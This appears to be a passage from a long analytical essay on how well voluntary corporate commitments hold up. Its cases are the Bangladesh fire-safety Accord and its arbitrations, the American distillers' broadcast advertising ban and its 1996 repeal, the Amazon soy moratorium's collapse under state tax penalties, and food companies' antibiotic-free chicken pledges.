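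By January 2018, inspectors had identified more than 118,500 hazards at over 1,800 factories. IndustriALL's *Global unions reach US$2.3 million Bangladesh Accord settlement with multinational brand* (2018) reports that factories had fixed 83 percent of the hazards found in the first round of inspections. But only 500 factories had completed at least 90 percent of their repairs, and the Accord expected all of them to finish by May.

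Most factories missed that deadline by years. In August 2025, 649 of 1,891 covered factories (34 percent) held a letter of recognition for their work on the initial hazards, according to *Monthly Report August 2025* (2025) by the RMG (ready-made garments) Sustainability Council. The council is the local body that now does the inspections.

The average repair rate looks better than this because a faulty cable counts as much as a missing sprinkler system. The RMG Sustainability Council's *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026) puts the rate at 81 percent of 156,325 hazards in June 2026. The rate was 92 percent for electrical hazards, but only 55 percent for fire alarms and 52 percent for fire suppression systems. The total number of hazards also keeps growing, with more than 60,000 found in follow-up inspections, so the rate can stay flat even when factories make many repairs.

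### The cases against two brands

In 2016 two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, brought cases accusing two brands of failing to make suppliers repair their factories on time and failing to make the repairs affordable. The unions asked that the brands set aside money for the repairs and pay workers extra for the danger. When the unions filed the second case, none of that brand's known suppliers had finished their repairs, and every one still had at least one high-risk hazard.

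Under the contract, disputes went first to the steering committee, which couldn't agree on either complaint. In one case, the three union representatives found that the complaint had merit and the three company representatives found that it didn't. The brands then argued that a deadlock was not a decision, so the unions had nothing to appeal. If this argument had succeeded, the companies on the committee could have blocked any case by voting together. The tribunal rejected the argument in September 2017, in the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Procedural Order No. 2* (2017).

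Both brands settled before the tribunal could hear the main arguments, one in December 2017 and the other in January 2018. The January settlement came eight days after the unions filed their reply, according to Covington (2018), the law firm that represented the unions. The second brand to settle agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 to a fund for workers' causes. By June 2018 both brands had met their obligations, and the tribunal closed the cases in July, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018).

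The cases show that outsiders can get money from a company that breaks a voluntary promise. IndustriALL also reports that the claim itself sped up some repairs. Repairs at one factory went from about 50 percent complete to more than 90 percent in a year, although many of the brand's other suppliers were still near 50 percent.

The cases were weaker as a deterrent. The $2.3 million was less than the Accord's maximum fee over five years, and the $2 million for repairs came to at most about $13,000 per factory. The tribunal kept the brands' names secret, so customers couldn't punish them. Each case took well over a year to settle, and the unions could bring them partly because their lawyers worked for free. The tribunal also never ruled on what a brand must do to keep its promise to make repairs affordable, which was probably the most expensive promise in the contract.

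The tribunal also never had to decide whether the arbitration clause could bind an unwilling brand, because both companies agreed to arbitrate these particular disputes, though they said the clause had defects that might make it unworkable. The next version of the Accord named the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague as the place for future cases.

### Opposition in Bangladesh

Factory owners had to carry out most of the repairs but had no seat on the Accord's steering committee. They also make up much of the country's political establishment, according to *Fears for Bangladesh garment workers as safety agreement nears an end* (Paton, 2021). The government publicly criticised efforts to increase regulation and union membership in the industry, and it rejected 73 percent of applications to register new unions in 2015.

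Brands and unions signed a second Accord in June 2017 to extend the programme to May 2021. It allowed an earlier handover to a national regulator, but only if a committee that included the brands, the unions, the manufacturers' association and the government unanimously agreed that strict conditions had been met. The inspections instead went to a new private body, the RMG Sustainability Council, which took over the Accord's staff and operations in Bangladesh on 1 June 2020. Its board has 18 seats, split equally between factory owners, brands and labour groups. Miran Ali, vice president of the manufacturers' association, welcomed the end of "the regime of foreigners coming and prescribing what Bangladeshis have to do."

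The handover gave the owners of the inspected factories a third of the votes, which could have made the scheme ineffective. Progress stalled at first. More than 1,000 factories were behind schedule when the Accord's office closed, and The Daily Star found that the number had barely changed a year and a half later. A labour activist told the newspaper that the council had carried out too few inspections during the pandemic. But the inspections continued, and the number of factories that had finished their initial repairs rose from about 227 in 2019, according to Just Style, to 649 in 2025.

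### Renewal, and the brands that left

The accord faced a bigger threat in 2021, when the brands' obligations were about to expire. Campaigners told Dazed that brands wanted to work through the new council without signing another binding contract. The unions walked out of the talks ten days before the deadline. The two sides later agreed to extend the old terms for three months. In August they settled on a new contract, the International Accord, which also committed the brands to expand the program to other countries.

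The signatories renewed the accord in November 2023 for three years, with an automatic renewal for another three. IndustriALL's *Brands commit to long-term future and expansion of International Accord* (2023) notes that the second term needs no new negotiations. Brands therefore have one fewer chance to leave simply by not signing. The International Accord announced that the agreement had a record 300 signatories by September 2026.

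The Bangladesh programme has a separate agreement, which expires on 31 December 2026. According to TexTalks' *International Accord reaches 300 brands as Pakistan safety programme expands*, the parties were preparing to negotiate its renewal because hundreds of factories still had hazards to fix.

Pakistan got its own programme in January 2023. When it came up for renewal three years later, more than 100 brands signed again, but IndustriALL reported that four had said they would not, including Hugo Boss and the Polish company LPP, which had been directly connected to Rana Plaza. FashionUnited's *Hugo Boss and LPP urged to rejoin Pakistan Accord* describes a protest outside a Hugo Boss shop in London on the anniversary of the collapse. Campaigners said suppliers to both companies had not fixed gates that inspectors found could trap workers. Hugo Boss remains in the International Accord. It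 has only eight main factories in Pakistan, but LPP has more than 100 suppliers there, so a small presence can't explain both decisions.

The Alliance closed in 2018, at the end of its planned five years, and announced that it would pass its work to a local monitoring organisation. Its telephone helpline for workers is still running. By January 2026 it had received almost 520,000 calls, according to FashionUnited's *How useful are grievance mechanisms for garment workers?*

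### Whether the contract made the difference

*Binding Power* (Anner 2018) credits the Accord's results to a combination of its legal force, the unions' share of control and the duty to drop unsafe suppliers. Their separate effects are hard to measure because the Accord had all three from the start. The brands that signed may also have been more willing to pay for safety than those that refused.

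The Alliance is the closest thing to a comparison group, and it did better than one might expect if legal force were essential. It inspected to the same standards as the Accord, published its reports and cut off more factories. It was also quicker to help workers who lost wages when a factory closed, giving them up to two months' wages from its own fund and often paying part of it within days. The Accord promised more but expected factory owners to pay, and at one factory the unions were still negotiating more than a year after it closed. Some of the unions that had signed the Accord preferred the Alliance's speed.

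But the Accord influenced the Alliance. Donaghey and Reinecke, who interviewed 69 people involved in the two schemes, conclude that the Alliance had to come close to the Accord's standard to look credible. For example, the Alliance added protection for workers against reprisals nine months after it began. The Alliance would probably have been weaker without a binding rival.

The scale of the disaster best explains why so many brands signed in 2013, since they had turned down much the same contract after Tazreen. It explains the later renewals less well. Pakistan's programme began more than ten years after the country's worst factory fire, which killed over 250 people in 2012. By then the brands had a working model in Bangladesh, and unions and campaigners were still pressing them to extend it. Reinecke and Donaghey attribute the original Accord partly to this alliance of unions, which represent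 workers, and campaigners, who can mobilise customers.

The contract probably mattered most between renewals. For years at a time, it removed the easy option of withdrawing openly, and the unions could pursue a brand that stayed in but did too little. Once a term ended, a brand could leave without breaking its word, and the unions had to rely on persuasion and protest again, as they did with Hugo Boss.

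## The American ban on broadcast advertising of spirits

American distillers promised in 1936 not to advertise spirits on the radio, and in 1948 they extended the promise to television. Unlike the clothing brands in Bangladesh, they were not bound by a contract, and brewers and winemakers had made no such promise. The distillers stayed off the air almost completely until 1996, when Seagram, a large distiller, began advertising on television. The distillers' trade association withdrew the ban within months.

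### How the ban began

When national Prohibition ended in 1933, distillers went back into business knowing that many Americans wanted them closed again. In the Christian Science Monitor's *Furor Brewing Over Seagram Plan for More TV Liquor Ads*, a spokeswoman for the distillers' association describes the radio ban as an olive branch from companies that were grateful to have their licences back. She says they saw television as "radio with pictures" when it arrived.

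The government had also put pressure on radio stations. In February 1934 the Federal Radio Commission, which licensed stations, reminded them that children and non-drinkers were listening, and said that any station "unmindful" of this would face a hearing when its licence came up for renewal. The National Association of Broadcasters' *NAB Reports* (1934) pointed out that the commission had no power to ban liquor advertising outright, and interpreted the warning as covering spirits but not beer or table wine. Broadcasters then wrote their own codes against advertising spirits, so the distillers were giving up airtime that many stations were already reluctant to sell them.

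The distillers' association voted for the radio ban in December 1935, according to *Advertising of Alcoholic Beverages* (Mulock, 1985), though most accounts date the ban to 1936. *Broadcasting* (1950) reports that the association's members represented 90 percent of the country's distillers. The association's May 1948 resolution only "urged" members to refrain from advertising on television and named no penalty.

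Brewers took advantage almost at once. *Beer Sponsors Show Sharp Rise* (Jaeggin, 1949) found that brewers and their distributors had more than tripled their use of radio and television. Their spending largely replaced the revenue broadcasters lost when the major networks refused liquor commercials.

### Early defectors

The ban was politically useful to the distillers. Between 1948 and 1954, Congress held six sets of hearings on whether to prohibit broadcast advertising of alcohol. Broadcasting Telecasting (1956) reported that at another hearing, a lawyer for the advertising industry cited the absence of liquor commercials as evidence that advertisers could police themselves. Congress passed none of the bills to prohibit alcohol advertising on the air.

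A few stations tested the ban in 1958. WCRB in Boston carried vodka commercials on a late-night music programme, but dropped them after the president of the broadcasters' association criticised stations that took such business. Television Digest questioned people in the industry that year and found no sign of wider defiance. A temperance campaigner told the magazine that stations like WCRB helped his side's campaign for a federal law a lot, so the rest of the industry had a reason to stop them.

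Three years later Publicker, a Philadelphia distiller that didn't belong to the association, bought airtime for a bourbon on about 30 stations and ran a separate campaign for a blended whiskey in more than 20 markets. Publicker was free riding on the political calm that the other distillers' restraint had helped to create. But most of the stations were small, and the association knew of no member that had broken the ban, according to Broadcasting Telecasting's *Hard liquor advertising on radio-tv* (1961). Broadcasters feared that liquor commercials would provoke Congress into banning beer and wine commercials too.

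Liquor companies wanted airtime when a respectable station offered it. WQXR, the radio station of the New York Times, announced that it would ignore the broadcasters' code and take whisky advertisements after 10:30 p.m. Time reported that the distiller Schenley and a Scotch brand soon bought every available slot, worth up to $70,000 a year.

### The cost of staying off the air

In 1982 an antitrust case brought by the Justice Department ended the broadcasters' codes. The networks kept their own rules against spirits, but the industry no longer had a common one. By then the distillers' sales had begun a long decline. Thomas Hemphill's article in the policy magazine Regulation (1998) gives these figures:

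| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Spirits sold in the United States | 200 million cases (1979) | 135 million cases (1996) |
| Spirits' share of the alcohol market | 44 percent (1970) | 29 percent (1995) |
| Beer's share of the alcohol market | 45 percent (1970) | 59 percent (1995) |

In 1995 brewers spent $626 million on television advertising alone, while distillers spent $227.6 million on all advertising, according to figures from the distillers' association reported in the Los Angeles Times (1997).

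The ban was probably not the only cause of the decline. Wine's share barely changed, although winemakers were as free to advertise as brewers. Americans were also becoming more health-conscious and more worried about drunk driving, and many were moving to weaker drinks. Most of the lost sales were in whiskey, while vodka, rum and tequila gained market share under the same ban. Still, a company decides whether to keep a promise based on what its executives think it costs, and the distillers thought television was helping beer take sales from spirits. An industry official quoted in Bourbon+'s *Did You Know Liquor Ads Were Once Banned?* calls the ban "not the world's greatest decision."

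### Seagram's advertisements and the repeal

Seagram's executives set out their plan to advertise on television in a 27-page memorandum in the autumn of 1995. They had evidence that television advertising had raised sales of other products, including cameras and nicotine patches. They considered announcing that they would no longer follow the ban and launching a prominent commercial for Absolut vodka, but chose to start quietly on cable and local stations.

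Seagram's commercial for Crown Royal whisky first ran on cable in March 1996, according to the Los Angeles Times (1996). In June it appeared on a local station in Corpus Christi, Texas, and drew national attention. Allied Domecq had already advertised a brandy on Spanish-language channels for five years without many others following. This time other distillers responded quickly. The American distributor of Baileys asked its agency to inquire about local television time, and Sidney Frank Importing soon did something similar. By October most members of the distillers' association reportedly wanted to end the ban.

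On 7 November the association's eight-member policy board voted unanimously to end the ban. The companies on the board sold about 90 percent of the spirits in the country.

The association's president, Fred Meister, said that the ban had put distillers at a competitive disadvantage. Anthropic made the same argument about its Responsible Scaling Policy when it revised the policy in 2026. The distillers also complained that the ban encouraged "the mistaken perception that spirits are somehow harder or worse than beer or wine," according to the Roanoke Times' *Liquor Makers Repeal Ad Ban* (1996). A 12-ounce beer, a 5-ounce glass of wine and 1.5 ounces of spirits contain about the same amount of alcohol. The head of the beer wholesalers' association replied that people don't pour standard measures, and that a gin and tonic could contain as much alcohol as almost one and a half beers.

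The distillers had a fair point about unequal treatment, but it was as good an argument for taking beer ads off television as for allowing spirits ads. Hemphill notes that some industry analysts thought the distillers would gain either way, since a government crackdown on all alcohol advertising would hurt the brewers more.

### Political pressure and the networks' refusal

In June, President Clinton had asked distillers to pull their advertisements. Two days after the vote, he told them to "get back on the ban," and said they had kept it for half a century "for the simple reason that it was the right thing to do" (Clinton (1996), in *The President's Radio Address*). The Republican leader in the Senate, Trent Lott, called the repeal "a big mistake." Representative Joseph Kennedy had already proposed making the ban law.

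None of this led to a new federal prohibition. In May 1996 the Supreme Court had struck down Rhode Island's ban on advertising liquor prices, which made it much harder to defend a law against truthful advertising. Seagram had begun its cable advertisements before then, but the other distillers could take the ruling into account when they voted. In July 1997 the Federal Communications Commission, the successor to the radio commission, split two to two on whether to open an inquiry. Officials at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began investigating alcohol advertising, but one of them said it would be hard to justify treating spirits differently from beer and wine.

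The broadcasters put up more resistance. ABC, CBS and Fox refused to take spirits commercials, and NBC recommended that its stations do the same. Some large radio groups that had carried such advertisements without complaint now banned them. Hemphill thought the broadcasters were protecting their income, because they could lose their beer advertising as well if there was a public backlash. The head of one cable network suspected that the networks didn't want to anger the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, who had urged them to reject the advertisements. The commission was about to decide whether broadcasters had to pay for new digital channels.

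But the networks' affiliates could make their own decisions about local commercials, as the Los Angeles Times' *Clinton Urges TV, Radio to Reject Liquor Ads* (1996) notes. Only about 50 local and cable stations were running spirits advertisements in early 1998. A few years later the distillers' association counted about 200 local television stations, 2,000 radio stations and 200 cable systems that had accepted them since the repeal, according to Broadcasting & Cable's *Does TV need a nip?*

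In December 2001 NBC broke with the other networks by agreeing to run spirits advertising for the drinks company Diageo. It began with branded messages about responsible drinking and planned to move on to ordinary product advertising, but gave up in March 2002 under pressure from Congress. The Los Angeles Times (2002) reports that local stations, many of them owned by the networks, had by then been selling time to distillers for years, even during the Super Bowl. Spirits commercials could therefore appear during programmes whose networks refused to carry such advertising.

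### The code that replaced the ban

The distillers replaced the ban with a code of 26 provisions on where spirits advertisements could appear and what they could show. Its main limit on placement was very loose, because companies read it as requiring only that more than half of the audience be of legal drinking age. Only 30 percent of Americans were under 21, so a programme could have an audience much younger than the general population and still carry spirits advertisements.

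Some alcohol companies didn't meet even this standard. For its report *Self-Regulation in the Alcohol Industry* (Evans and Kelly 1999), the FTC examined eight large companies, including brewers and winemakers. Four could show that nearly all their advertisements complied. Two had never collected the necessary data on audiences. The other two had weeks when many of their advertisements, including 25 percent of one company's television advertisements, reached mostly underage audiences. Nobody outside the industry reviewed complaints.

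The industry then raised the required share of adults in the audience to 70 percent in 2003 and 71.6 percent in 2011. The distillers also began to publish complaints and their review board's decisions, and FTC (2003) found that self-regulation had improved since its first report. By the FTC's fourth report, 93.1 percent of placements met the 70 percent standard, according to Next TV's *FTC Report Gives Props To Alcohol Marketing Self Regulation*. Because the placements that failed were mostly in media with small audiences, those that met the standard accounted for 97 percent of the times anyone saw or heard an advertisement.

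Public-health researchers have found less favourable results. *Youth Exposure to Alcohol Advertising on Television*, which the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published in 2013, found that almost a quarter of alcohol advertisements in 25 large television markets exceeded the limit of 30 percent underage viewers. The study covered only programmes popular with young people and used local audience figures, so it doesn't contradict the FTC's average. It also reports that young people's exposure to alcohol advertising on television rose by 71 percent between 2001 and 2009, largely because distillers advertised more on cable.

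Better compliance would remove only a small part of this exposure. *Too young to pour*, a 2025 review, cites an estimate that underage viewers saw alcohol advertisements on cable 28.5 billion times in 2017 and 2018. Only 2.3 percent of those viewings broke the industry's rules. The old ban did not cover beer or wine, but it kept nearly all spirits advertising off television, whereas distillers can comply almost perfectly with the new code and still reach very large numbers of teenagers.

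How much this affects drinking is less clear. In 1985 the FTC found no reliable basis for concluding that advertising significantly affected alcohol abuse. Later studies that followed young people over time link exposure to advertising with earlier and heavier drinking, though teenagers already interested in alcohol may watch more of the programmes that advertise it.

### Why it lasted so long and ended so quickly

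A promise that binds only some competitors should hurt them more each year, because the others can keep building their brands and taking customers. The distillers' experience after 1979 fits this well, but brewers had been free to advertise since the 1930s, so one might have expected the ban to collapse much earlier.

The ban most likely lasted because distillers had very little to gain by breaking it. Until 1982 the broadcasters' codes kept spirits advertising off most stations, and Publicker's campaigns show how few others were available. Spirits sales also didn't peak until 1979, so distillers had less reason to envy the brewers. And because nearly all distillers observed the ban, none had to pay for television campaigns to keep up with the others. The promise was therefore seriously costly for perhaps 17 of its 60 years, and those 17 years are the better guide to how long a company will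 keep a costly promise.

Before 1996, a distiller that stayed off television lost customers mainly to beer. Once Seagram began advertising there, other distillers could lose customers to Seagram as well. Seagram also showed that the penalty for breaking the ban was small. The president criticized the company, but it was still a member of the association in 1998.

The defection probably wouldn't have ended the ban if the other distillers had been content with it, since they had ignored Publicker and the brandy commercials. Distillers had been planning how to reverse their falling sales since the early 1990s, and their unanimous vote within months suggests that most were glad of the excuse. The major networks had beer revenue to protect and refused spirits ads for another five years.

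## The Amazon soy moratorium

In July 2006, companies that bought about 90 percent of the soy grown in the Brazilian Amazon promised not to buy any from newly cleared forest land. The promise was originally for two years, but the traders kept it for more than 19. They then left almost together, after several Brazilian states had made it expensive to stay. The American distillers had also abandoned their advertising ban almost together, but in the soy case no competitor had quit first.

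### The campaign and the promise

In 2003–04 the Brazilian Amazon lost more than 27,000 square kilometres of forest, and soy was one of the causes. On 1 May 2004, protesters gathered at a new grain terminal in Santarém owned by Cargill, the largest American grain trader, according to Mongabay's *Amazon Soy Moratorium* (2017). Few consumers buy directly from grain traders, so Greenpeace pressured the traders' customers. Its 2006 report *Eating up the Amazon* linked chicken eaten in Europe to soy from cleared forest, as Rausch describes in *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium*. McDonald's and Walmart decided to stop using such soy (University of Wisconsin-Madison, 2015), and traders such as Cargill had to respond.

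The traders' two associations announced the moratorium about two months after the report appeared. They renewed it every year or two until 2016, when they extended it indefinitely. At first it excluded soy from land cleared after 24 July 2006. The parties later moved the date to 22 July 2008 to match Brazil's new Forest Code, in effect allowing soy from land cleared in the intervening two years.

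### How it worked

A working group of traders, environmental organisations and government agencies ran the scheme. Each year it mapped the Amazon's soy fields by satellite and compared them with the government's deforestation maps. In 2020/21 it monitored 109 municipalities, which contained 98 percent of the soy area, according to the Soy Working Group's *Soy Moratorium*. Analysts inspected each cleared patch of 25 hectares or more by eye, using up to 20 images. The group then used a public land registry and field visits to identify farms that had broken the rules, and put them on a list that traders had to check before buying.

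The list blocked about 2,000 farms in 2022/23, or 5 percent of the total, according to *End of the Soy Moratorium puts 13 million hectares in the Amazon* (Rajão, Valdiones and colleagues, 2026). Blocked farmers could still sell to cooperatives or smaller traders, usually at a lower price.

The rules covered only the part of a farm where soy grew, so a farmer could clear forest for cattle and keep selling soy to Cargill. *Brazil's Soy Moratorium* (Gibbs, Rausch and colleagues, 2015) found that at least 627 soy farms in Mato Grosso, the state that grows most of the Amazon's soy, had illegally cleared forest since the pact began. Traders had excluded only 115 farms for violating the moratorium.

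### How much forest it saved

Before the pact, nearly 30 percent of new soy fields in the Amazon replaced forest. Gibbs and colleagues found that the figure had fallen to about 1 percent by 2014. The soy area still grew from 1.64 million hectares in 2007 to 7.28 million in 2022, according to WWF-Brasil's *Joint statement in defence of the Amazon Soya Moratorium*, because farmers planted on land cleared years before.

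In the 109 monitored municipalities, average annual deforestation fell from 10,503 square kilometres in 2002–2008 to 2,641 in 2009–2020. This 75 percent fall overstates the moratorium's effect, because the government was also creating reserves, raising penalties and restricting loans to farmers who broke forest law.

To separate these effects, *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation* (Heilmayr, Rausch and colleagues, 2020) combined three comparisons: before and after 2006, land suitable for soy versus other land, and the Amazon versus the neighbouring Cerrado savanna, where the pact didn't apply. In the Amazon, the yearly deforestation rate fell by 0.98 percentage points more on soy-suitable land than on other land. In the Cerrado, the difference was 0.42 points, which must have had some other cause. Subtracting this from the Amazon figure leaves 0.56 points for the pact, and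 a model that estimates all three comparisons together gives 0.66.

The pact reduced clearing on soy-suitable land by an estimated 35 percent or so in its first decade and saved about 1.8 million hectares of forest, with a margin of error from 0.9 to 2.7 million. *The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium* (Rausch, Reis and colleagues, 2026) repeats the estimate. It covers clearing for any purpose on land where soy could grow, though some press reports describe it as a fall in deforestation linked to soy. The pact could affect ranchers and speculators too, because newly cleared land was worth less if nobody could sell soy from it to the main traders.

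The effect depended heavily on whether anyone could identify violations. The table shows the estimated change in the yearly deforestation rate on soy-suitable land in Mato Grosso and Pará after the pact began.

| Working group monitored the area | Farm in the public registry | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | −0.16 (not statistically significant) |
| Yes | No | −1.14 |
| No | Yes | −1.15 |
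| Yes | Yes | −1.53 |

Registration had no significant effect where the pact didn't apply, so the traders' threat and the government's records seem to have worked only in combination. Heilmayr and colleagues found no sign that the pact had pushed clearing into nearby parts of the Cerrado, but they couldn't rule out effects further away. A farm lobby later submitted a study to Brazil's Supreme Court claiming that the pact had not reduced deforestation. Experts interviewed for Repórter Brasil's *Estudo opõe ruralistas e ambientalistas no STF* (2026) criticised the study's methods.

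The pact also survived a hostile national government. In 2019 members of Jair Bolsonaro's administration joined the soy growers in attacking it, and total deforestation in the monitored municipalities rose to its highest level since 2008. But the traders stayed in the pact, and farmers still converted little forest to soy. Compliance slipped slightly, as soy grown in violation of the pact rose from less than 2 percent of the Amazon's soy area in 2018/19 to 2.5 percent in 2020/21 and about 3.4 percent in 2022.

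Keeping the promise cost the traders fairly little during these years. They gave up soy from a small share of farms and had plenty of other soy to buy. In return, they could reassure European customers without each building its own tracking system.

### What the farmers objected to

The farmers' main complaint was that private companies had overruled the law. The Forest Code lets many landowners in the Amazon clear up to 20 percent of their land, but the moratorium excluded soy grown on land cleared after 2008, even if the clearing was legal. Aprosoja Brasil, the soy growers' association, said this had caused losses without compensation, especially for small and medium-sized farms that had always followed the law (Bouças 2026, *End of soy moratorium could add 1.4m hectares to Amazon deforestation*). Some politicians also resented what they saw as foreign interference in how Brazilians use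 their land.

Rausch and colleagues think the losses were small. They found only 739,000 hectares of soy-suitable land that owners had cleared legally after 2008, most of it on properties that don't currently grow soy. They also compared areas under the pact with nearby areas outside it and found no systematic difference in the average price farmers received.

This evidence has some limits. Staff of Greenpeace and WWF-Brazil, which helped run the moratorium and defended it in court, co-wrote the study. An average price can also hide losses at the farms on the list. Rausch and colleagues estimate that soy farmers could still legally clear about 60,000 hectares of forest, while Rajão and colleagues count 835,000 hectares that the authorities could potentially approve for clearing.

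But few of the blocked farmers seem to have obeyed the law. Rajão and colleagues cite an assessment by Abiove, the association of soy processors and traders, that 97 percent of the deforestation on blocked farms was unauthorised. The farmers' objection seems fair in principle, but it applied to only a small part of what the moratorium stopped.

### How the states made it expensive

In 2024 Mato Grosso passed a law against the moratorium. According to the challengers' description in *ADI 7774 MC / MT* (2025), from Brazil's Supreme Court (STF), the law denied tax incentives and public land to agribusiness companies whose buying policies avoided products from recently deforested areas. Their petition, *Inicial ADI 7774*, quotes the law's sponsor, Paulo Araújo, as wanting companies in such moratoriums to face legal consequences.

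Justice Flávio Dino suspended the law in December 2024, days before it would have taken effect. In 2025 he partly lifted the suspension, restoring the section on tax from 1 January 2026. According to a colleague's opinion in STF's *ADI 7774 MC-REF / MT* (2025), he reasoned that a state doesn't have to give new tax benefits to companies that demand more than the law does. Brazil's federal government opposed the state law in court, but Mato Grosso controlled the tax incentives.

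State auditors estimated that grain traders received about 4.7 billion reais in tax incentives between 2019 and 2024, according to The Star's *Soy trading firms to exit Amazon protection pact*. The American companies ADM and Bunge each received about 1.5 billion reais, or roughly 250 million a year. Cargill, China's Cofco and Brazil's Amaggi also benefited. Rondônia, Tocantins and Maranhão passed similar laws, so a trader couldn't solve the problem by leaving Mato Grosso.

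The traders also faced an antitrust case. Brazil's competition agency, Cade, called the pact "anticompetitive" in 2025 (de Oliveira, Fearnside and Börner, 2026, *Revive Brazil's soy moratorium*) and investigated whether the traders had formed a cartel. Farmers also sued, and one suit in Mato Grosso asked for more than 1 billion reais in damages. Rausch and colleagues argue that their price comparison rules out price-fixing. But the cartel allegation also covered the traders' coordination on whom to buy from, which made the moratorium effective. If each trader had chosen its own rules, a blocked farmer could have sold to another large buyer.

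Dino's November 2025 order in STF's *ADI 7774 TPI / MT* (2025) suspended all court cases and administrative proceedings about the pact until the Supreme Court could rule. This put the antitrust investigation on hold, but the tax section of Mato Grosso's law still took effect on 1 January 2026. Abiove and the participating companies withdrew from the pact that month. Abiove said that any company could remain if it was willing to give up the state's tax breaks. By July the moratorium's website listed no signatories, according to Mongabay's *End of Brazil's soy moratorium risks millions of hectares of Amazon rainforest* (2026).

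Mato Grosso penalised companies for keeping their promise, whereas the penalty in the decision rule normally falls on a company that breaks one. A trader that stayed in the moratorium would have lost its tax breaks, while competitors that left kept theirs. American officials had similarly pressed banks to leave their climate alliance, and the Pentagon has penalised Anthropic for insisting on limits to the military use of its models.

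### The Supreme Court's ruling

On 12 August 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the moratorium was constitutional but also upheld the tax provisions of the laws in Mato Grosso and Rondônia. Dino called this a balance in which companies could choose whom to buy from and states didn't have to fit their tax policy to those choices. Justice Edson Fachin, the court's president, argued that a state may not use taxes to punish companies for protecting the environment. Three other justices thought the court should have left the moratorium's legality to Cade, according to Tribuna do Paraná's *STF valida moratória da soja e mantém restrições estaduais*.

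The court also ordered an end to the lawsuits and antitrust proceedings against the pact, according to The Brazilian Report's *The Supreme Court saved the Soy Moratorium. The traders had already left*. The traders then had little reason to fear a cartel ruling or large damages, though growers in Mato Grosso said they would look for ways to revive their claims. But the tax penalty remained, and Abiove's president, André Nassar, said that members were unlikely to rejoin, according to El Destape's *La justicia de Brasil respalda las leyes que congelaron un pacto*. This suggests that the tax penalty was enough by itself to keep them out. Restarting a pact may also be harder than maintaining one, since the first trader to return would be the only one paying the penalty.

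In June 2026 the Office of the United States Trade Representative cited the Mato Grosso law in its case for a 25 percent tariff on Brazil, arguing that pressure on companies to abandon their forest policies gave Brazil an unfair trade advantage. But a national tariff gives an individual soy trader little reason to rejoin the pact, because the trader would pay the tax penalty itself, while any tariff relief would benefit exporters in general.

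### What may happen to the forest

Rausch and colleagues estimate that the end of the pact will lead to 1.4 million hectares (±0.67 million) of additional deforestation over the next decade, equal to about 17 percent of the area cleared in the Brazilian Amazon over the past decade. The projection is based on the pact's estimated effect between 2006 and 2016, so it could be wrong if conditions have changed since then. It also leaves out the recent growth of the Amazon's biofuel industry, which could increase demand for crops.

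Aprosoja replied that official deforestation alerts had fallen by 37.5 percent between August 2025 and May 2026, and that alerts in the first half of 2026 were the lowest for that period in a decade. These figures are weak evidence against the projection. The traders left in January, so at least half of the ten months came before the pact ended. AP's *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy moratorium* (2026) notes that deforestation had also been falling for other reasons under President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. Clearing could therefore keep falling and still be higher than it would have been with the pact. The growers are right that illegal clearing, which the projection includes, remains illegal. How much the pact's end matters will depend partly on how well the government enforces the law.

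### The promises that remain

Rausch and colleagues report that most of the companies that left still have their own public commitments to reduce deforestation in their supply chains. These companies gave up the moratorium to save their tax breaks, but they may have kept their own pledges because a company can write its own pledge loosely enough that it costs very little. The Mato Grosso law covered companies' internal buying policies as well as joint agreements, so a trader that enforced a strict pledge there could presumably lose the same benefits.

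Cargill has already loosened its reporting. It used to count soy as free of new deforestation only if it came from land cleared before the moratorium's 2008 cut-off date. It then moved the date to 2020, and the share of its soy that qualified rose from 94 to 99.3 percent, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Cargill estaria deixando de seguir regras que impedem a compra de soja*. Land cleared between 2008 and 2020 no longer counts against the company.

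Traders may also apply stricter rules only for customers who ask for them, as Rausch and colleagues warn. The European Union has rules against importing goods from deforested land, though it has weakened and delayed them. But it buys only about 19 percent of the soy grown in the Amazon, while China buys about 30 percent. A trader could send soy from long-cleared land to Europe and soy from newly cleared land elsewhere. Farmers who clear forest could then still sell to most of the market, whereas under the moratorium nearly all the large traders refused to buy from them.

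## Antibiotic-free chicken and cage-free eggs

American food companies each wrote their own promises about how farmers raise chickens, whereas the soy traders shared one set of rules. Some companies promised to sell only chicken raised without antibiotics, and several hundred promised to stop using eggs from caged hens. Tyson and Chick-fil-A openly replaced their antibiotic promises with a weaker one. Many restaurants and manufacturers kept their egg promises, but most of the big grocers did not.

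### Two antibiotic standards

Farmers have long given antibiotics to chickens and other livestock to make them grow faster. The drugs kill vulnerable bacteria, but resistant ones survive and multiply. If the resistant bacteria infect people, the same drugs may no longer cure the infection. Quartz reports that over the past decade many countries, including the United States, have begun to restrict the practice as evidence of this danger has grown.

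The label "No antibiotics ever" rules out all antibiotics, while "No antibiotics important to human medicine" allows antibiotics that doctors don't rely on. These are mainly ionophores, which control coccidiosis, a parasitic gut disease common in poultry. Neither the World Health Organization nor the US Food and Drug Administration considers ionophores important for human medicine, according to CIDRAP's *Tyson to drop 'No Antibiotics Ever' label from some chicken products*.

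Tyson, the largest American chicken producer, had faced a dispute over this distinction years earlier. In May 2007 the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) let it label chicken "raised without antibiotics," then withdrew the approval because Tyson's feed contained ionophores. According to AVMA's *Tyson must stop advertising chicken as raised without antibiotics* (2008), two competitors, Perdue and Sanderson Farms, sued, and a federal court ordered Tyson to stop advertising the claim. By then the USDA had approved a narrower label that covered only antibiotics that affect resistance in humans, which is close to the standard Tyson uses today.

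### Why the companies switched

Chick-fil-A, a fast-food chain, promised in February 2014 that within five years it would sell only chicken raised without any antibiotics, and it finished the change in 2019. Tyson made the same change to its own-brand retail chicken in 2017. In 2023 Tyson announced that it would move to the weaker standard, and Chick-fil-A followed in spring 2024. The restaurant chain Panera Bread also loosened its rules, according to Salon's *Chick-fil-A is ditching its “no antibiotics ever” label* (2024).

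Chick-fil-A said it doubted it could keep buying enough chicken that met the stricter standard. The promise had strained its supply chain from early on, according to Nation's Restaurant News' *Chick-fil-A shifts its antibiotics-free commitment*. Tyson's decision the year before may have made such chicken harder to find.

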